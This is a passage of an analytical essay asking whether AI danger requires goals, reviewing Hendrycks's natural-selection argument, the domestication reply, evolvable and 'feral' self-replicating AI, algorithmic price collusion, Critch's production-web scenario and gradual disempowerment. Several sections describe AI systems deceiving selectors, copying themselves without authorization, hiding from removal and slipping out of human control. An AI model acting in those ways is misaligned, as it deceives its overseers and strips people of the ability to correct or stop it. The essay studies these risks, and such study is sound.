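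Hendrycks argues that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection without reproducing themselves as animals do. Companies, armies and individual users want different things from AI, so there will be many different systems. Developers build new systems from old ones, and they reuse architectures and data that worked before even when they train a network from scratch. Some systems also attract more users and imitators than others.

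Hendrycks also appeals to the Price equation, a general formula for evolutionary change. In its simplest form, where copies inherit a trait unchanged, it is

change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) / w̄.

Here z is how much of the trait a system has, w is the number of copies it leaves, and w̄ is the average number of copies. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if systems with more of the trait tend to leave more copies. Suppose half of all AI systems flatter their users, and customers buy three new copies of each flattering system and two of each frank one. The covariance is 0.25 and the average number of copies is 2.5, so the share of flattering systems grows by 0.1, from 50% to 60%, in one round. The equation applies equally well to genes, software and habits.

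Hendrycks expects the covariance between selfishness and copying to be positive for several reasons. A system with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that never breaks it, and will sometimes do better in business. A system that people have built into their daily operations is harder to switch off than a standalone one, so it is more likely to still be running in a few years. A system can also win customers by seeming more useful than it is. Once a system has worked for months without needing correction, checking it looks like a waste of money, so its owners give it more freedom in order to keep up with rivals who have already done so.

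He adds that this has been going on for years. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. Its successors learn by themselves, and their developers often discover what they can do only after releasing them. At each step, developers chose the more capable method even though it was harder to understand. This is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but not that the resulting systems are selfish, because an opaque system may be perfectly docile.

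Safe systems would not solve the problem if less scrupulous developers kept building unsafe ones. Suppose that one system in a thousand is unsafe, but that in each round developers and customers make 10% more copies of each unsafe system than of each safe one. Under the replicator rule, unsafe systems will be in the majority after about 73 rounds. That would take 73 years if each round were a yearly product release, but Hendrycks thinks that AI generations could eventually pass in minutes.

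Hendrycks considers whether AI systems might evolve to cooperate with people, as many animals do with one another. Animals help those who may return the favour, but people would have little to offer systems that were better than them at everything. Animals also help their relatives, but AI systems would have much more in common with each other than with people. Both mechanisms might therefore lead AI systems to cooperate with one another but not with people. He places more hope in giving AI systems good motivations, and in institutions strong enough to restrain competition.

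His argument is about agents, not predictors without goals. He expects AI systems to vary in their goals and planning ability, and says that Darwinian selection becomes worrying when it acts on agents because they can adapt their behaviour and affect the world directly. He contrasts an AI that intends to act selfishly with a nuclear meltdown, in which radiation spreads without trying to or planning around the people containing it. Like Bengio and colleagues, he thinks that a goal makes a dangerous system much worse.

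Part of the argument still applies to predictors. Lewontin's conditions don't include a goal, so a population of forecasting systems could meet them. The flattering systems in the earlier example would still spread if they had no interest in being popular, as long as customers bought more copies of them. The reasons based on seeking power or resisting shutdown are harder to apply, because a system that only outputs probabilities has few ways of doing either. Experiments could help answer whether selection could turn a predictor into something that steers.

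### The domestication reply

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they deny that we can infer much from this about what AI will be like. Dog breeding meets the conditions too, because dogs differ, they inherit their parents' temperaments, and some have more offspring than others. But breeders have often favoured meek and obedient dogs, and owners often kill aggressive ones or stop them from breeding. Selection can therefore produce the opposite of selfishness if people select for docility.

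They accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of "natural selection" halfway through. He uses Lewontin's minimal definition, which includes breeding, to show that natural selection applies to AI, but he relies on examples from the wild, where no breeder is choosing, to show that it produces selfishness. Both sides can accept the Price equation and still disagree about the sign of the covariance between selfishness and reproduction. If developers and customers make 10% more copies of safe systems than of unsafe ones, the unsafe share falls from half to about one in a thousand in the same 73 rounds.

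Boudry and Friederich prefer to ask how closely a process resembles evolution in the wild. Wild animals inherit most of their traits from one or two parents and change in small steps. AI developers borrow ideas from many competitors at once and can redesign a system from scratch. The biggest difference is that developers have some idea of what a change will do before they make it, and they choose which systems to release.

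Competition does not necessarily make products more dangerous, either. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer, because passengers avoid airlines with bad records and regulators enforce high standards. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am plane over Lockerbie in 1988, the security failures that came to light contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI will be harder to regulate than aviation. AI has many more uses, so regulators can't easily list the ways it might fail, and engineers don't understand the inner workings of a neural network as well as those of a jet engine.

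They answer this last difficulty by noting that breeders succeeded for thousands of years without understanding genetics. They also mention that breeders' potatoes were often poisonous because a dormant gene had become active again. The potatoes support their claim that selection can be opaque without producing selfish creatures. But a poisonous potato has no goal either, so the example does little to reassure anyone worried about AI systems without goals. People controlled the breeding, wanted something harmless and still got a harmful result.

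Boudry and Friederich note that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". An army could breed AI systems for lethality, as some people have bred dogs for fighting. They claim only that selfishness and a drive for dominance will not appear by default while people control which systems get copied.

### Breeders and ecosystems

The argument resumed in 2026 with *Evolvable AI*, in which two biologists and an AI researcher warned that AI systems may soon evolve in the full Darwinian sense (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026). They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without anyone directing it. Boudry considers this much the same as his own distinction between domesticated and feral AI.

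Müller and colleagues disagree with Boudry about how far AI has moved from breeding towards an ecosystem. One example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the result. Müller and colleagues see this as a step towards open-ended evolution. Boudry replies that it is still breeding, because the agents have to do well on coding tests chosen by people.

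Müller and colleagues also object that nobody is in overall charge of AI's reproduction. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and different users will favour different traits. Boudry answers that no one was in charge of medieval crops or dogs either. Thousands of farmers and owners produced many different breeds because they wanted different things. He accepts that some people will select AI systems for holding users' attention or for attacking computers, but he traces the resulting harm to human motives such as profit.

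Boudry's answer addresses who is to blame more than how much danger there is. A company that keeps whichever version of a product holds attention longest may never learn how that version does it. A product with no goal can therefore cause harm as a side effect that nobody chose.

The strongest objection is that developers select AI systems for intelligence, whereas breeders selected animals for traits such as coat colour and milk, which have little effect on whether a farmer can control them. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* (2026), which summarizes the work of Müller and colleagues, warns that selecting for intelligence will make AI systems more able and more likely to deceive people and escape their control. Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed every human player without becoming harder to control. That is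 a fair answer to the claim that intelligence brings a desire for power. But a chess program can only choose chess moves, so its good behaviour is little evidence of how an equally capable system would behave if it could run code and send messages.

In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues add that breeders can judge an AI system only by its behaviour, so they are likely to miss a very rare catastrophic failure. If a system fails once in a million uses, a test of 10,000 uses has about a 1% chance of revealing the problem. Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* (2026) that dog breeders also judged by behaviour for millennia. They did, but a dog that bites once in a million encounters does limited damage, so breeders did not need to detect the problem in advance.

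Both sides agree about what would happen if AI systems began to reproduce without human supervision, which Boudry and Friederich call "going feral". People would try to destroy the copies, and unless they destroyed them all, they would be selecting for copies that are hard to destroy. If each sweep removed 99% of ordinary copies but only half of those that could hide, and the survivors multiplied between sweeps, the ratio of hiding copies to ordinary ones would grow 50-fold with each sweep. Starting from one in a million, hiding copies would make up about 86% of the population after four sweeps. A sweep that destroyed every copy would leave nothing to select, which is why the Hungarian centre's summary calls for human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete".

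Boudry thinks that feral AI will probably appear at some point, by accident or by design, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He expects a long contest to follow, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which docile AI systems help to hunt the feral ones and neither side wins permanently. Müller and colleagues think that the danger is closer. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions to do so, and others in which systems exploited security flaws to make unauthorized copies. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities. A system that can copy itself has still overcome a major obstacle to starting a lineage, although one successful copy is not enough to make one.

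### Telling blind selection from guided selection

The most direct evidence is a record of who makes the copies. Boudry and Friederich use control of reproduction as their test, as biologists do for animals. Most house cats choose their own mates, so many biologists regard them as only partly domesticated. For AI, an investigator would trace each running copy to its source and check whether a person approved it. If many copies had no such approval and were themselves the source of further copies, humans would have started to lose control of selection.

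Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest that regulators make such checks by asking whether a system can create new instances of itself, whether its prompts, memories or tools persist in later versions, how these change, what makes some versions more successful than others, and which outside resources the system can reach. They also suggest requiring developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records, so that investigators could see which version came from which.

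Records of approval don't show that people guide the selection if they approve whatever the software shows them. A stronger test is to change what the selectors want. If developers switch from favouring long answers to favouring short ones, a population under their guidance should produce shorter answers within a few rounds. If a trait keeps spreading after developers have tried to remove it, something other than their preferences determines which systems get copied.

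Deception is the hardest trait to test in this way, since a deceptive system may appear to have whatever traits its selectors want. Boudry says a Darwinian case would need deceptive systems to outcompete honest ones over many generations, with the deceptiveness inherited and helping them to spread. He thinks selection currently works against deception, because developers train against it when they notice it. His reply doesn't cover deception that they miss. To find that, investigators would need an audit that plays no part in deciding which systems to keep. If developers discarded every system that failed the audit, they would also be selecting for systems that could pass it dishonestly.

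Selection among pure predictors is always guided if the test is who controls reproduction, because a system that only returns probabilities can't copy itself. Lineage records would show a developer or customer choosing at every step. They could also show an unwanted trait becoming more common because it came with a wanted one, as sometimes happened with poison in new potato varieties.

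## The view that markets steer without anyone intending the result

Businesses copy one another, and those that keep losing money close. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that this is enough for an economist to predict where an industry will go, even if its managers can't. In his account, imitation corresponds to heredity and innovation to mutation, and the businesses that make a profit survive. Some innovation is accidental, because a manager who copies a successful rival badly may end up with something better.

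Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago, each on a road chosen at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so soon all the cars still moving are on that road. Someone who arrived late might think the drivers had planned well. If the petrol is moved to another road, cars stranded there start again and the traffic shifts, although no driver has changed course.

His example of rising wages is closer to real business. Suppose every manager in an industry truthfully reports that higher wages have not changed how many people they employ. The industry can still shift towards machinery without anyone deciding that it should, because firms with fewer workers per machine now have lower costs and are more likely to survive. If labour-heavy firms start as half the industry, and 5% of them close each year compared with 1% of the others, they will make up about 30% of the survivors after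 20 years.

Economists, most famously Milton Friedman, later used a similar argument to defend the assumption that firms behave as if they maximized profit, but Alchian claimed less. A firm survives by making some profit, which requires it to do better than its actual rivals, just as somebody wins a race even if all the runners are loafing. Competition also selects only from what firms have tried, so an industry may stay far from the best it could do. Alchian did not deny that managers have purposes, but he left purposes out at first to see how much of an economy's order would remain, and then added imitation and trial and error.

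He also warned that long survival may be luck. In an example he took from the mathematician Émile Borel, two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, and each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. The chance that a pair is still playing after n tosses is about √(2/(πn)). At one toss a second for eight hours a day, about 80 of the million pairs would still be playing after ten years, and about eight after a thousand. The game does not meet Lewontin's conditions for selection, because no pair has a trait that improves its chances in the way that taking the right road or having a low ratio of workers to machines does.

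### The zero-intelligence traders

The rules of trading can give a market a direction within minutes, much faster than bankruptcy can. The economist Shyam Sunder found the best evidence for this by accident. In the late 1980s he taught a course on program trading, which the press had blamed for the 1987 stock market crash. Sunder (2023) recalls in *The importance of structural rationality* that his students first traded by keyboard and then wrote programs to trade for them. They wanted to compete against a program of his, so he and his colleague Dhananjay Gode wrote one whose strategy took a single line of code.

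The market had six buyers and six sellers of an unnamed good. Each buyer knew privately what a unit was worth to them, and each seller knew what a unit would cost to supply. A buyer who paid $70 for a unit worth $100 gained $30. The traders used a continuous double auction, in which buyers call out rising bids and sellers call out falling offers until a bid and an offer meet. In theory, the price should have been $82–86, where supply equals demand, but no trader knew enough to work that out.

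Gode and Sunder wrote two versions of their program. The unconstrained version called out a random whole number from 1 to 200. The constrained version also chose at random, but a buyer never bid more than the unit was worth to it and a seller never asked for less than the unit's cost. Neither version had a memory, learned or used information about other traders' actions. *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) reports that Gode and Sunder compared both versions with business students under five patterns of supply and demand.

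*Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993) measured efficiency as the traders' total gain as a share of the largest total possible. The students and the constrained programs both reached about 99%, while the unconstrained programs reached no more than about 90%. Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency comes largely from the structure of the auction and not from the traders' motives, intelligence or learning. The result surprised them so much that they spent months looking for a bug.

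A small market in *On the Behavioral Foundations of the Law of Supply and Demand* (Brewer, Huang and colleagues, 1999) shows why random bidding does so well. Seven buyers value a unit at 140, 125, 110, 95, 80, 65 and 50, and seven sellers have costs of 30, 35, 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60. The total gain is highest, at 360, when the first six buyers trade with the first six sellers. The buyer at 140 can bid higher than anyone else and so tends to trade early, and the seller at 30 also tends to trade early.

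Now suppose the buyer at 50, who should not trade, gets lucky and buys from one of the cheaper sellers. The other six buyers can still trade with the other six sellers, and the total gain is 350, or 97% of the maximum. The loss is small because the people the mistake brings in are nearly as well suited to trading as those who should have traded. In a simplified model that Sunder describes, expected efficiency stays at about 80% or higher even with unlimited numbers of unsuitable traders.

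These programs are about as close to having no goals as traders can be. They also expect nothing, so expectations can't drive their market as they do in a bank run. The auction still meets the definition of steering, because it takes the programs from a huge variety of random starts to nearly the same total gain, and would do so again if someone cancelled half the bids.

### What random bidding leaves out

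The programs were much worse at finding the right price. In the seven-buyer market, the first trade could take place at any price from 30 to 140. If the best-placed traders deal first, the last pair will be the buyer at 65 and the seller at 55, so their price must be close to the predicted range of 55 to 60. Prices then approach the prediction only because the traders who could have agreed on more extreme prices have already left.

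Brewer and colleagues tested this by preventing supply and demand from running out. Whenever a participant used up a chance to buy or sell, the software passed the same chance to someone else. Prices still converged among human traders but not among the random programs. Convergence among the programs had depended on the market emptying, whereas the people were learning something from earlier trades.

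Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, found that even in ordinary markets, the average price among random traders can be far from the predicted price if supply and demand have different shapes. Probability theory gives the size of the gap in advance. In an extreme case, every seller has a cost of 50, every buyer values a unit at 150, and there are more sellers than buyers. Competition among the sellers should push the price down to about 50. But random traders agree on prices scattered between 50 and 150, so their average stays above 50 however many days they trade. The market is still perfectly efficient, because each sale creates a gain of 100 at any price in that range. Cliff and Bruten then gave the traders an elementary form of machine learning, which brought their prices much closer to those of human traders.

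Gjerstad and Shachat report in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* that prices within a trading period typically had a standard deviation of 8.53 among the constrained programs, compared with 1.70 among people and 1.74 in a model with simple learning. They ask whether anyone would say that a wheat market had settled if one buyer paid $624, the next $371 and a third $736.

Their other objection matters more for the question of goals. Gode and Sunder called the limit on bids a budget constraint and treated it as part of the market's rules. A real budget stops people from spending money they don't have, but it doesn't stop a buyer with $200 from paying $150 for something worth $100 to them. A market's organizers couldn't enforce a limit that did, since they don't know what the good is worth to each buyer. Gjerstad and Shachat conclude that the limit is a fact about the traders, who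 refuse to make themselves worse off.

This objection is right, and Sunder comes close to granting it when he writes that traders need the judgment to avoid losses. The auction produces most of the result, but it needs traders who turn down bad deals. A program that bids a random number below a ceiling does not choose its bid for the bid's effects, so it has no goal in the strict sense. But somebody with an interest in the result set the ceiling, and people who think markets do contain goals can point to that.

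"Efficiency" here measures only the traders' own gains, so an efficient market can still harm other people. If the random programs traded a fuel that poisoned a river, they would still capture nearly all of their possible gains, and nothing in the auction would protect the people downstream. Even the traders' gains are less secure outside the laboratory, where markets depend on one another. Ladley describes a study in which efficiency dropped once traders could take part in several linked markets.

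### The $23 million book about flies

Two simple rules can also drive a market somewhere absurd. In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two sellers on Amazon were asking more than a million dollars each for new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, a textbook on developmental biology. He watched the prices for several days and worked out the pattern. Once a day, one seller set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other then set its own at 1.270589 times the first's. A full round therefore multiplied each price by

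0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268.

A price that rises almost 27% a round goes from $100 to more than $23 million in 52 rounds. The higher price peaked at $23,698,655.93. Then somebody apparently stepped in, and one of the sellers cut its price to $106.23.

Eisen guessed that the first seller had a copy and wanted to undercut its rival slightly. The second probably had no copy, and charged more so that it could buy one from the first if an order came in. Each formula made sense on its own. If the product of the two multipliers had been less than one, the same formulas would have driven the prices towards zero.

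Neither formula had a goal, but together they raised the price until nobody would buy the book, which defeated both sellers' purpose. If the sellers had corrected the price but kept the formulas, it would have climbed again. But the episode is weak evidence of danger, because the formulas could only set prices, anyone who looked at the page could see that something was wrong, and customers were free to ignore the offers. Two formulas that settled at a price 20% too high would have been harder to spot.

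### Algorithms that learn to charge more

More capable pricing software can do that. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari and their colleagues had simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. Each program kept a table of estimated long-run profits for each price, given the prices both programs had charged in the previous round. It usually chose the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tried another, and updated the table. The programs could not communicate, and their instructions did not mention cooperation.

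After hundreds of thousands of rounds, the programs typically earned profits 70–90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to undercut the other. The other cut its price too, which made the undercutting unprofitable, and both gradually raised their prices again over the next several rounds. Human cartels defend high prices in a similar way, but these programs learned to do so by trial and error.

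There are signs of this outside simulations. Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. In places with two competing stations, profit margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted the software. The evidence is indirect, because they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. But the result is hard to explain by better demand forecasting, which should also have helped a station that adopted the software alone. Sara Fish and colleagues (2024) also found that language models told to pursue long-run profit soon settled on high prices, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices were.

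A more recent result suggests that the threat of a price war isn't necessary. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, which Eshwar Ram Arunachaleswaran, Natalie Collina and colleagues presented in 2025, considers a seller that adopts a "no-regret" algorithm, a learning method guaranteed to do about as well in the long run as the best single fixed price. A second seller then looks for a profitable way to price against it. Prices provably end up close to the monopoly level, even if the second seller uses a fixed mixture of prices that never responds to the first seller, so a regulator would find no threats in either program.

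All of these systems pursue profit, so they are not examples of danger without goals. The learning programs choose prices based on how much money they expect to earn, so they have a goal in the strict sense. But nobody gave them the goal of colluding, and in the 2025 result it is hard to find collusion in either program. Inspecting each system's goal separately would not have revealed the harm to customers.

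### Robust agent-agnostic processes

The AI researcher Andrew Critch applied this kind of reasoning to human extinction in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same result regardless of who carries out each step. Critch gives the example of friends walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and if one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one person to leave the group.

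His main story is about a "production web". Competing technology companies sell software that does the work of managers, and firms that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms start to trade mainly with each other, because they can make deals faster than people can follow. Eventually they can mine, build and manufacture without outside help. At first the public benefits from cheap goods and generous payments for those who lose their jobs. Regulators can't keep track of what the firms are doing, and even their boards can't tell whether the firms are serving people or just keeping them quiet. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the factories are too well defended and too necessary to shut down. The firms gradually use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

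Critch then retells the story with variations that all end the same way. In one version, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, banks automate to keep up with the firms instead of being bypassed, and governments demand detailed reports on what the firms are doing. Some countries then relax their rules to attract business, and the rest have to follow or fall behind. Critch compares the pressure to produce to a control loop, because it keeps removing whatever slows production down, whether that is a manager, an engineer or a bank. He advises against treating the process as an agent, and adds that some processes of this kind are good for people.

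He concludes that repairing or shutting down one system may not help, since another will take over its role. People would also have to weaken the pressure, for example through agreements that let firms slow down together. He makes a similar point about two countries that each promise to answer any attack with total destruction. A false alarm can start a war whether a computer launches the missiles or an officer launches them on a computer's advice.

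These are stories, so a writer can change the participants and keep the outcome. A real test would replace the participants and see what happened, and Sunder's market comes close to that. With supply and demand unchanged, people and random bidders achieved almost the same efficiency, but the random bidders' prices were far less stable. The market also worked less well when the replacement traders were willing to make losses. The production web similarly depends on how its participants behave, because it needs firms that will adopt almost anything to stay competitive.

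### Would a loyal firm let it happen?

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want), questioned the story in the comments below it. The owners of a firm don't want production for its own sake. An automated firm that served them faithfully could trade just as fast and invest just as heavily, so Christiano asked which decision would show it turning against them. If food and oxygen were running out, a loyal automated chief executive should work as hard to secure them as it had to secure steel, and should also warn the board. If it did neither, the main cause would be ordinary misalignment in the firm's AI rather than competition.

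He also doubted that the pressure was strong enough. Suppose that most of the economy reinvests 99% of its income, while people who want to live well reinvest only 95%. Christiano reckoned that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, their share of it would have fallen by about half. If growth is simply proportional to the share reinvested, the fall is closer to a third:

10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69.

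In either case they would be thousands of times richer than when they started.

Critch answered that the boards would give up control themselves. At first, the automated chief executive checks regularly that it is doing what the board wants. The checks slow the firm down, so the board tells it to make more decisions alone, even after it warns that the results will suit the board less well. Every board would prefer all the firms to slow down, but none can risk doing so alone. Each step looks sensible given what the other firms are doing, but the small departures from what people want add up. Critch saw this mainly as a failure to bargain, and thought that more researchers should work on helping firms and countries reach agreements.

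Christiano was not persuaded, because he considered a system that satisfies its board with each decision while drifting away from what the board really wants to be a standard case of misalignment. Another participant argued that a few governments could force a slowdown, and would do so if honest AI advisers told them that everyone, including themselves, was going to die. Critch was less confident. He put the chance of two or more cultures racing each other to extinction in this way this century at 10% or more, compared with about 3% for a takeover by a single system.

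Christiano's question is a serious problem for the story as Critch tells it. The firms' "true objectives" are opaque products of training, so they may well have been misaligned from the start, and the systems that run the firms plainly have goals. But a firm's loyalty to its owners doesn't protect anyone else. A firm could serve its shareholders perfectly while ruining the water of people who held no shares, without any hidden objective. Governments exist partly to prevent this, so it matters whether they would still respond to the people affected.

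### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they can't run without them. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. People can therefore push back by voting, striking, emigrating, or refusing to pay or fight.

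If AI can do people's work more cheaply, institutions need people less and have less reason to look after them. A government that collects most of its revenue from AI companies would be like an oil-rich state that can fund itself without taxing its citizens. Such states can be generous, but their citizens have less leverage if they are not. Losing influence in one area also makes it harder to keep in others. Companies that no longer depend on workers can spend their profits on lobbying for looser rules, and AI-generated news and entertainment may make the change seem normal or welcome. Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose control this way without any AI system trying to seize power.

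The most common objection, which resembles Christiano's, is that if people own AI systems that are loyal to them, they can live on the income, ask the systems for honest advice about where events are heading, and vote for taxes or limits before it is too late. Kulveit and colleagues reply that competition would penalize those who acted first, and that the institutions people would use to correct the problem are the ones losing their incentive to respond to them. There is some historical evidence for both sides. Democracies have kept paying pensions to people who no longer work, but pensioners have votes, and many governments extended the vote only after they had come to depend on mass armies and mass taxation.

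Unlike the production web scenario, this argument does not depend on the AI systems' goals. When a bank replaces its loan officers with a model that only estimates the risk of default, the officers can no longer object to a policy by refusing to carry it out. Customers can reward the cheaper bank without caring how it makes its decisions. People can lose influence this way even if the model does not prefer any outcome, as long as banks keep using it in place of staff and customers keep choosing those banks. So far the argument rests mostly on analogy, since no society has replaced enough of its workers, officials and soldiers to test it.

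## The view that the goals are still there, in the parts or in the whole

Anyone who thinks danger needs goals can reply that these examples do contain goals. Natural selection and markets might have goals of their own, which people overlook because they assume goals require a brain. Or the goals might belong to the participants. Firms want profit, buyers want bargains, and the depositors who start a bank run want their money back.

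### Goals in the whole

The philosopher Daniel Dennett made the best case for ascribing goals to a process like selection. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways of predicting what something will do. The first is to work from what it is made of and the laws of nature. The second is to assume that it will work as its makers intended, as people do when they set an alarm clock, even if they don't know what is inside it. The third, the "intentional stance", is to treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act to get what it wants.

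For Dennett, anything that this method predicts reliably and in detail really has beliefs and desires, because there is nothing more to having them. A lectern doesn't qualify. You could correctly predict that it won't move by supposing that it wants to stay at the centre of the civilized world and believes it is already there, but you already knew it wouldn't move and chose the desire to fit. Lightning is a harder case, because an electrician protected Dennett's water pump by using the idea that lightning always wants the best path to the ground but is sometimes tricked into taking a second-best one.

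Dennett denies that this makes goals a matter of taste. He imagines Martians who can calculate the path of every particle on Wall Street. They could predict each finger movement of a broker ordering 500 General Motors shares, but they might miss a pattern that exists whether or not anyone sees it: a different movement, or a different broker, would have had the same effect on the market.

Biologists rely on the same method when they ask why a bird lays four eggs. In *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts*, Dennett (1990) says they assume there is a good reason, then work out what would have to be true of the food supply and the chicks' chances of survival for three eggs to be too few and five too many. If a prediction fails, they look for something they left out. Dennett says this means taking the intentional stance towards natural selection itself.

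One objection is that selection can't think ahead. Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, accepts this and adds that selection can keep a useful variant only if one turns up. But he doubts that engineers are different in kind, because some are so set in their ways that they will adopt a good design only if it happens to occur to them.

The method also works on markets. An observer who assumed that Alchian's traffic "wanted" petrol and that his industry "wanted" low costs would have predicted both shifts correctly without knowing anything about the drivers or managers.

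### Unity of purpose

The philosopher Samir Okasha thinks this way of talking suits the products of selection much better than the process. Wilson gives the example of a cactus in a review of Okasha's 2018 book, *Agents and Goals in Evolution*. Biologists can usefully treat the cactus's spines as a survival strategy, even though the cactus has no plans. Okasha thinks this is legitimate if the organism has unity of purpose, meaning that its traits evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, normally its own survival and reproduction.

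*Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) describes cases in which this unity partly breaks down. Some male fruit flies carry genes on the X chromosome that destroy all the sperm carrying a Y. The genes benefit, but the fly produces far fewer viable sperm. An ant infected with a certain liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip. This makes a sheep more likely to eat the ant, which the parasite needs. A biologist who assumed that everything the ant did served the ant would not understand this behavior.

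Selection as a whole is much less unified than the ant. Von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, points out that natural selection makes predators better at catching prey and prey better at getting away. Markets are similarly divided, because competition rewards both the website that finds shoppers the lowest price and the software that helps sellers keep prices high. The only aim that fits every case of selection is that whatever out-reproduces its rivals should spread, which just restates the replicator rule as an aim.

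A defender of Dennett could limit the claim to smaller processes, such as one dish of bacteria under one drug, or one auction. These are more unified, but another of von Bülow's arguments applies to them. To explain what an agent does, we need to know its beliefs as well as its desires, because its beliefs may be false. A driver who wants to stop but mistakes the clutch for the brake will keep going. We almost never need this kind of explanation for selection. In a large population, over many generations, keen eyesight spreads if it helps, and saying that selection "believed" it would help adds nothing.

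Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes a similar condition, that talk of goals is justified only if it brings together cases that no simpler mechanism covers. If a sea creature waves its tentacles whenever it detects a particular chemical, a trigger explains the behaviour. If it gets food in many different ways, in response to many different signs, "it wants food" may be the only thing the episodes have in common. Drug resistance looks like the second case, since some bacteria pump the drug out, some break it down and others change the part of the cell that the drug attacks. But the replicator rule covers all of these without reference to a goal.

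Wilson objects that unity of purpose isn't a sharp test. If a single trait with a different origin disqualified an organism, hardly any would pass. If organisms need only a fair amount of unity, the test becomes a matter of degree, and even people fall short of a perfect score because they often want incompatible things. This is a good reason not to treat the test as a definition. But it does little to support the view that selection across whole ecosystems has goals, since such selection would score very badly.

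Freshwater plankton rise and sink with the daylight, as if to keep the light constant, but they probably benefit by avoiding predators. Their movements alone don't settle which of these is the goal. Okasha concludes that if goal-directedness is an objective property at all, the most promising candidate is an inner representation of the goal that helps to produce the behaviour. This is close to the strict sense of "goal", and nothing in a breeding population or an auction contains such a representation of where the whole process is heading.

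If Dennett is nonetheless right that selection has goals in the only sense anything does, then resistant bacteria are not a counterexample to the claim that danger needs goals. But the claim is then much less useful to AI developers, because building a predictor without goals does not remove the goals from whatever process decides which predictors to keep.

### Is a rare result a sign of intention?

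Bengio and colleagues make the same idea more precise. Their behavioural signature of intention is the reliable production of outcomes that "unaimed" behaviour would almost never reach. Evolved eyes seem to fit this description. A random arrangement of cells would hardly ever form a lens that focused light on a retina, yet vertebrates and octopuses evolved such eyes separately.

A toy example shows how selection does it. Suppose that an eye works perfectly only if 100 switches, each with two positions, are all set correctly. Someone who set them at random would succeed with a probability of 2^−100, or about one in 10^30. Now start with half of them right, flip one at random each generation, and keep the change only if the animal sees better. The expected number of flips needed to set the other 50 is

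100 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/50) ≈ 450.

The result scores 100 bits on Bengio's proposed measure of agency, and the procedure would reach it from any other starting arrangement, but no part of the procedure represents a finished eye. Real eyes are harder to build because not every change is useful on its own.

One response is that selection does have an intention, but this uses the word much more broadly than Bengio and colleagues do. In their 2025 paper, they explain goal-directedness with Hamlet's remark that nothing is good or bad "but thinking makes it so", and selection doesn't think. The broader sense would also cover the training of the Scientist AI, which is supposed to reliably find one of the rare accurate networks and so would intend to be accurate. If every process that finds something rare has a goal, nobody can build a useful AI without involving a goal.

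Another response is to take "unaimed" to cover everything that happens without a goal. Selection is then unaimed too, so eyes are not an improbable result of unaimed processes. The signature would be right about eyes, but nobody could apply it by looking at results alone. An investigator would first have to know everything that processes without goals can produce, and ruling out selection would be a large part of the work.

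The signature is better described as evidence of optimization. Dennett's 1990 paper suggests that results alone often reveal no more than that. He imagines a world in which skilled engineers have redesigned plants and animals for ages and hidden their work, and asks whether biologists there could tell. All the biologists he consulted agreed that artificial selection leaves no sure marks. Martian biologists who received a laying hen, a Pekingese, a barn swallow and a cheetah might notice that the hen neglects her eggs and that the Pekingese could not fend for itself. But they might also mistake the swallow for a pet because it likes to nest in buildings.

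Dennett considers whether a design would show foresight if it could have arisen only by getting worse before it got better. An engineer can accept a temporary loss for a later gain, whereas selection tends to remove the worse version. Even such a design would not be conclusive evidence, because a lineage might make the whole jump by luck, and it is unclear how improbable the jump must be before we should rule luck out.

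The safety argument loses little if we drop the word "intention". Bengio and colleagues base it on keeping feedback about a predictor's effects out of training. Eyes fit this account well, since survival supplied feedback about their effects. Dropping the word does change how to interpret a positive result. If a deployed predictor kept underestimating risk on exactly the questions that mattered for one disaster, investigators should look both for a goal inside it and for any process that had compared versions of it and kept the ones with certain effects.

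### Taking the goals out

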